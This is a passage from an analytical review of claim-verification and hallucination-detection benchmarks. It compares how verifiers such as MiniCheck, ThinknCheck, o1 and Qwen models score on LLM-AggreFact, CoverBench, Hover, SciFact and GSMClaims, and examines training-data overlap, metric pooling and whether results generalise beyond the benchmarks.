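Seo and colleagues' appendix has scores for twelve general-purpose models, which allow a rough test of whether a model's rank on the LLM-AggreFact sources predicts its rank on CoverBench. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When the twelve models are prompted without worked examples, the correlation is 0.84 with the corrected labels and 0.82 with the original ones. Adding MiniCheck, which would rank third of thirteen on the LLM-AggreFact sources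 and last on CoverBench, lowers the correlation with the corrected labels to 0.57.

The average may therefore work better for comparing models of the same kind than for comparing a specialised verifier with a general-purpose model. This limitation matters because developers often use the leaderboard to decide whether a small verifier can replace a large model.

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the twelve models' scores by an average of 5.2 points on the LLM-AggreFact sources but only 0.1 on CoverBench. The rank correlation fell to 0.53, which could be chance with so few models. Seo and colleagues think a few examples cannot cover CoverBench's variety of formats. A developer who chose a prompt by its score on LLM-AggreFact might see an improvement that does not carry over to tables.

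### Training on multi-step claims

Seo and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They trained one on 57,000 inference problems from ANLI and the other, ClearCheck, on the same problems plus 25,200 synthetic ones that take several steps to solve.

To make the synthetic examples, a larger model took a fact from a Wikipedia article, asked a question about it and answered from another article. For instance, the article on computers includes the fact that computers can execute programs, so the model could ask what a program is and answer from the article on computer programs. After several rounds, the model combined the facts into a claim that the collected articles support. To make unsupported claims, it altered a detail or removed some of the articles.

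| Training data | LLM-AggreFact sources | SciFact | CoverBench | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ANLI and multi-step examples (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| Gain | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

These scores come from the main text, so their exact level is uncertain, but the gains are clear. The gains amount to about 18 more correct verdicts on CoverBench and 15 on Hover, compared with three on the 983 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Together, the CoverBench and Hover gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They would be statistically significant unless the two versions disagreed on more than half of the claims, which is implausible for models that share most of their training.

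A developer who looked only at the usual benchmark would have seen a gain of 0.3 points and might have discarded the new data. The gain was probably small because few claims in the benchmark's sources depend on the chains of facts that ClearCheck learned to follow. There was room for a larger gain, since o1 with examples scores higher on the same sources.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of multi-step reasoning, because ClearCheck also had 44% more training data. A fairer comparison would have added 25,200 single-step examples to the ANLI-only version. Part of the gain on Hover may also come from its similarity to the synthetic examples, since both use Wikipedia. CoverBench is less similar to the training data, so the gain there is stronger evidence of a general improvement.

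### Arithmetic claims

Rao and colleagues compared MiniCheck with ThinknCheck, a small verifier they trained on written reasoning. They built a dataset of arithmetic claims, GSMClaims, from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. GPT-4o turned the facts of each problem into a document and wrote two claims about the answer, one with the correct value and one with a plausible wrong value, for a total of 2,634 claims. Rao and colleagues inspected a sample and found almost no errors.

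One supported claim is that Janet makes $18 every day at the farmers' market. In the original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each. The figure $18 does not appear in the document, so a verifier has to calculate it. ThinknCheck rejected the claim.

The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact and plain accuracy on GSMClaims, where guessing earns 50%.

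| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 77.4% | 51.3% |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1% | 52.2% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2% | 61.0% |

The margin of error on GSMClaims is about two points either way, so MiniCheck's result is indistinguishable from guessing and ThinknCheck's is barely better. Their scores on LLM-AggreFact do not reveal this weakness. Rao and colleagues tested only small verifiers on GSMClaims, however, and large general-purpose models have long solved most problems of this difficulty.

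ThinknCheck-Science had additional training on 614 SciFact examples and 398 from GSMClaims. As with ClearCheck, the specialised score rose much more than the benchmark score (8.8 points against 1.1). But Rao and colleagues don't say whether they removed the 398 training claims from the test. If they left them in and the model got them all right, its accuracy on the other claims would be only about 54%:

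$$\frac{0.61\times2634-398}{2634-398}\approx 0.54$$

Removing them might not be enough either, because the two claims about a problem share a document, and training a model on one could raise its accuracy on the other.

Some mistakes with numbers come from how precisely a verifier compares them, so better calculation would not correct them. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), a verifier rejected claims about model performance because it treated scores of 0.94 and 0.93 as different, although the dataset counts them as approximately equal.

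### Errors by domain

Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the small verifier's errors on LLM-AggreFact, SciFact and GSMClaims by type. They conclude that the errors differ dramatically between domains, but the percentages they report are not directly comparable, because those for LLM-AggreFact are shares of all examples, while the main ones for SciFact and GSMClaims are shares of errors.

The next table gives the published figures as shares of all examples. Multiplying a share of errors by the error rate converts it to this scale. The error rate is 47.8% on GSMClaims. On SciFact it is roughly 35%, estimated from the verifier's balanced accuracy of 64.7%.

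| Type of error | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact (estimate) | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a claim because its wording resembles the document's | 5.3% | – | 1.9% |
| Failing to combine evidence | 4.6% | – | 10.9% |
| Demanding explicit evidence for every part | – | 15% | 12.0% |
| Misreading negation or time | – | 12% | 0.4% |
| Miscalculating | – | – | 20.6% |

The domains differ, most obviously in arithmetic. On the common scale, failing to combine evidence is more than twice as frequent on GSMClaims as on LLM-AggreFact, so it is less characteristic of LLM-AggreFact than its rank there as the second most common error suggests.

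Rao and Callison-Burch also call misleading wording the dominant error on LLM-AggreFact, but that seems too strong. If the verifier gets about 20% of the claims wrong, the three types without published figures average 3.4% each, so the errors are spread fairly evenly over five types.

The excessive caution on SciFact may partly reflect a different labelling convention. One SciFact claim is that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map certain genetic variants. The verifier rejected it because the document does not mention the number of genomes, but SciFact labels it as supported. A verifier trained on LLM-AggreFact has learned to reject claims with any unsupported material detail, which could lower its score on SciFact.

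### Training on the benchmark's own sources

ThinknCheck's lead of 0.7 points over MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact is weak evidence that it is the better verifier. ThinknCheck was trained on about 19,000 claims from the benchmark's development portion, which come from the same source datasets as the test claims. It could therefore have learned those datasets' typical documents, shares of supported claims and labelling conventions. MiniCheck was not trained on these datasets, so it had to generalize further to score well on the benchmark.

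Rao and colleagues also don't say whether ThinknCheck's 78.1% is a macro average, like MiniCheck's 77.4%, or a pooled score. Pooling raises the scores of GauntletScore and Reader A by 3 to 4 points. If pooling raised ThinknCheck's score as much, its macro average is 74% or 75%, below MiniCheck's.

A model could also raise a pooled score by recognising which dataset a claim comes from, which is enough to score 69.2% without checking any claim. There is some evidence against this explanation. The version of ThinknCheck trained on the same claims but without reasoning scored only 57.5%, so either it failed to learn the shortcut or the score is not pooled.

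Rao and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for correct verdicts and the right output format. The model, which had already been trained on the reasoning, reached 74.2%, below ThinknCheck's 78.1%. A manual check suggested that it had started accepting claims because they reused the document's phrases. Training for accuracy on these sources can therefore encourage a model to rely on wording, although a longer run or a different reward might have worked better.

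Rao and colleagues could measure transfer directly by training on all but one source dataset, testing on the omitted one, and repeating this for each dataset. A verifier that had learned only patterns specific to individual datasets would do much worse in this test. If ThinknCheck still outperformed MiniCheck, the case for written reasoning would be considerably stronger.

### Two scores for MiniCheck on SciFact

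Rao and colleagues' main evidence that reasoning helps with unfamiliar claims is SciFact, where ThinknCheck gets 64.7% and MiniCheck 50.0%. However, Seo and colleagues report a score of 89.8 for MiniCheck on SciFact. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Rao and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | SciFact's development set | 89 claims left after filtering and auditing |
| Balance of labels | Possibly unequal | 42 supported, 47 unsupported |
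| Metric | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
| MiniCheck's score | 50.0% | 89.8 |

The metric is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* notes that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points when some labels are much more common than others, but balanced accuracy already corrects for much of that. The corrected labels don't explain the difference either, because MiniCheck scored 88.7 before the correction.

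Filtering cannot explain the difference either. In a separate test, Seo and colleagues' filters kept 71 of 100 SciFact claims. If MiniCheck got 89% of the kept claims right and every removed claim wrong, its accuracy on all 100 would still be about 63%, well above 50%.

A problem with Rao and colleagues' set-up is more likely. The version of ThinknCheck without reasoning scores 21.7%, whereas giving the same answer every time would score exactly 50.0%. A model that simply lacked skill would also score near 50%. Reversing all of this version's verdicts would raise its score to 78.3%. Swapped labels alone cannot be the cause, because correcting them would reduce ThinknCheck's own score to 35.3%. Counting unreadable answers as mistakes could explain the 21.7%, but Rao and colleagues do not report how many there were.

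Changing a verdict after the model has given it can affect accuracy. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested rules that replace a verdict when the model's own assessment of the evidence does not support it. The rules lowered accuracy by six points on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. In an example from another dataset, the model's reasoning correctly refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict field read "supported". The rules changed this to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

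ThinknCheck's 14.7-point lead over MiniCheck on SciFact should not count as evidence of better generalisation until someone runs both verifiers on the same claims with the same code. Seo and colleagues' result suggests that MiniCheck handles scientific claims well, at least those that pass the study's filters. SciFact therefore does not show the same weakness as CoverBench and Hover.

### Detectors outside their training data

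Research on other ways of detecting unsupported output adds evidence that good scores may not transfer. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned detectors that rely on a language model's internal activations on RAGTruth, then tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the detectors' AUC (0.5 is chance) for responses from Llama-2 7B.

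| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

Much of detectors' apparent skill on RAGTruth comes from its mix of tasks. Annotators found errors in 86% of Llama-2 7B's responses based on business data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A program that flags every response based on business data and no others reaches an AUC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading method at the time, does only slightly better, and its AUC on the three tasks separately is 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577.

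For a program that only answers yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so the score of 0.712 is another case where pooling rewards recognising where a text comes from. Verifiers don't use internal activations, so they won't necessarily transfer as badly, but the same evaluation mistake could make a verifier look more capable than it is.

In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) warn that their benchmark gives an advantage to detectors trained on RAGTruth because it draws heavily on that dataset. RAGTruth supplies about 41% of the benchmark's 6,461 texts. The overall score is the plain average of six task scores, but two of the tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth data and a third includes some.

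Leaving out the two tasks that contain only RAGTruth data shows the size of that advantage. The scores below are F1 for finding sentences with errors.

| Detector | All six tasks | Without the two RAGTruth tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.63 | 0.71 |

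MiniCheck moves from just behind the two RAGTruth detectors to well ahead of them. When the detectors have to mark the exact words that are wrong, the Llama-2 detector ranks first over all six tasks, with 0.52 against 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Without the two RAGTruth tasks, it falls to 0.40 and GPT-5-mini leads with 0.46. Giving every task equal weight did not prevent the problem, because several tasks shared a source.

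Differences between rows are more reliable than differences between columns, because F1 depends on how common errors are. In one set of older summaries, 91% of the texts contain errors, so a detector that flags everything gets a very high F1. Training can make a detector flag too much. Huang and Lane found that PsiloQA, whose training examples nearly all contained errors, did so on other data, while the Llama-2 detector flagged too little.

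Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *OpenHalDet*, a wider comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including code and mathematics. They find that how well a detector works depends on both the task and the model that wrote the text. Access to a model's internal states raises the best achievable score but does not make a detector reliable across tasks.

### Newer models on the harder datasets

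MiniCheck 7B and o1 both date from 2024. Liu and colleagues tested two open models from 2026 on Seo and colleagues' corrected claims, giving the models worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | LLM-AggreFact sources | CoverBench | Hover | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 86.7 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 89.8 |
| o1 with examples | 90.9 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.6 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 89.0 |
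| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 89.0 |

The Qwen models score 2 or 3 points higher than MiniCheck on the benchmark's sources but about 20 points higher on CoverBench, so o1 is not the only model that does much better than MiniCheck on complex material. The Qwen models do not clearly improve on o1, and the larger one scores slightly below the smaller one on three of the four groups. Remaining label errors may limit all of these scores.

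In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested other general-purpose models on Hover and the eleven LLM-AggreFact sources. Their Hover scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini are within half a point of Seo and colleagues' scores on the original labels, so Si, Wang and colleagues probably used the same sample with those uncorrected labels. On Hover, GPT-4.1 scores 82.6, o3 scores 81.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scores 80.0.

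Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average on the LLM-AggreFact sources by 8.0 points, from 76.8 to 84.8, but raised its score on Hover, where claims take several steps to check, by only 3.3 points. With reasoning on, it had the highest average on the LLM-AggreFact sources among the nine models with complete results, but ranked only fifth on Hover.

None of these studies tests the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may have closed the older gaps, or the decision models that now lead the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. The decision models are harder to judge from this evidence because, like MiniCheck, they give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Running them on CoverBench and Hover would show whether they share MiniCheck's weakness.
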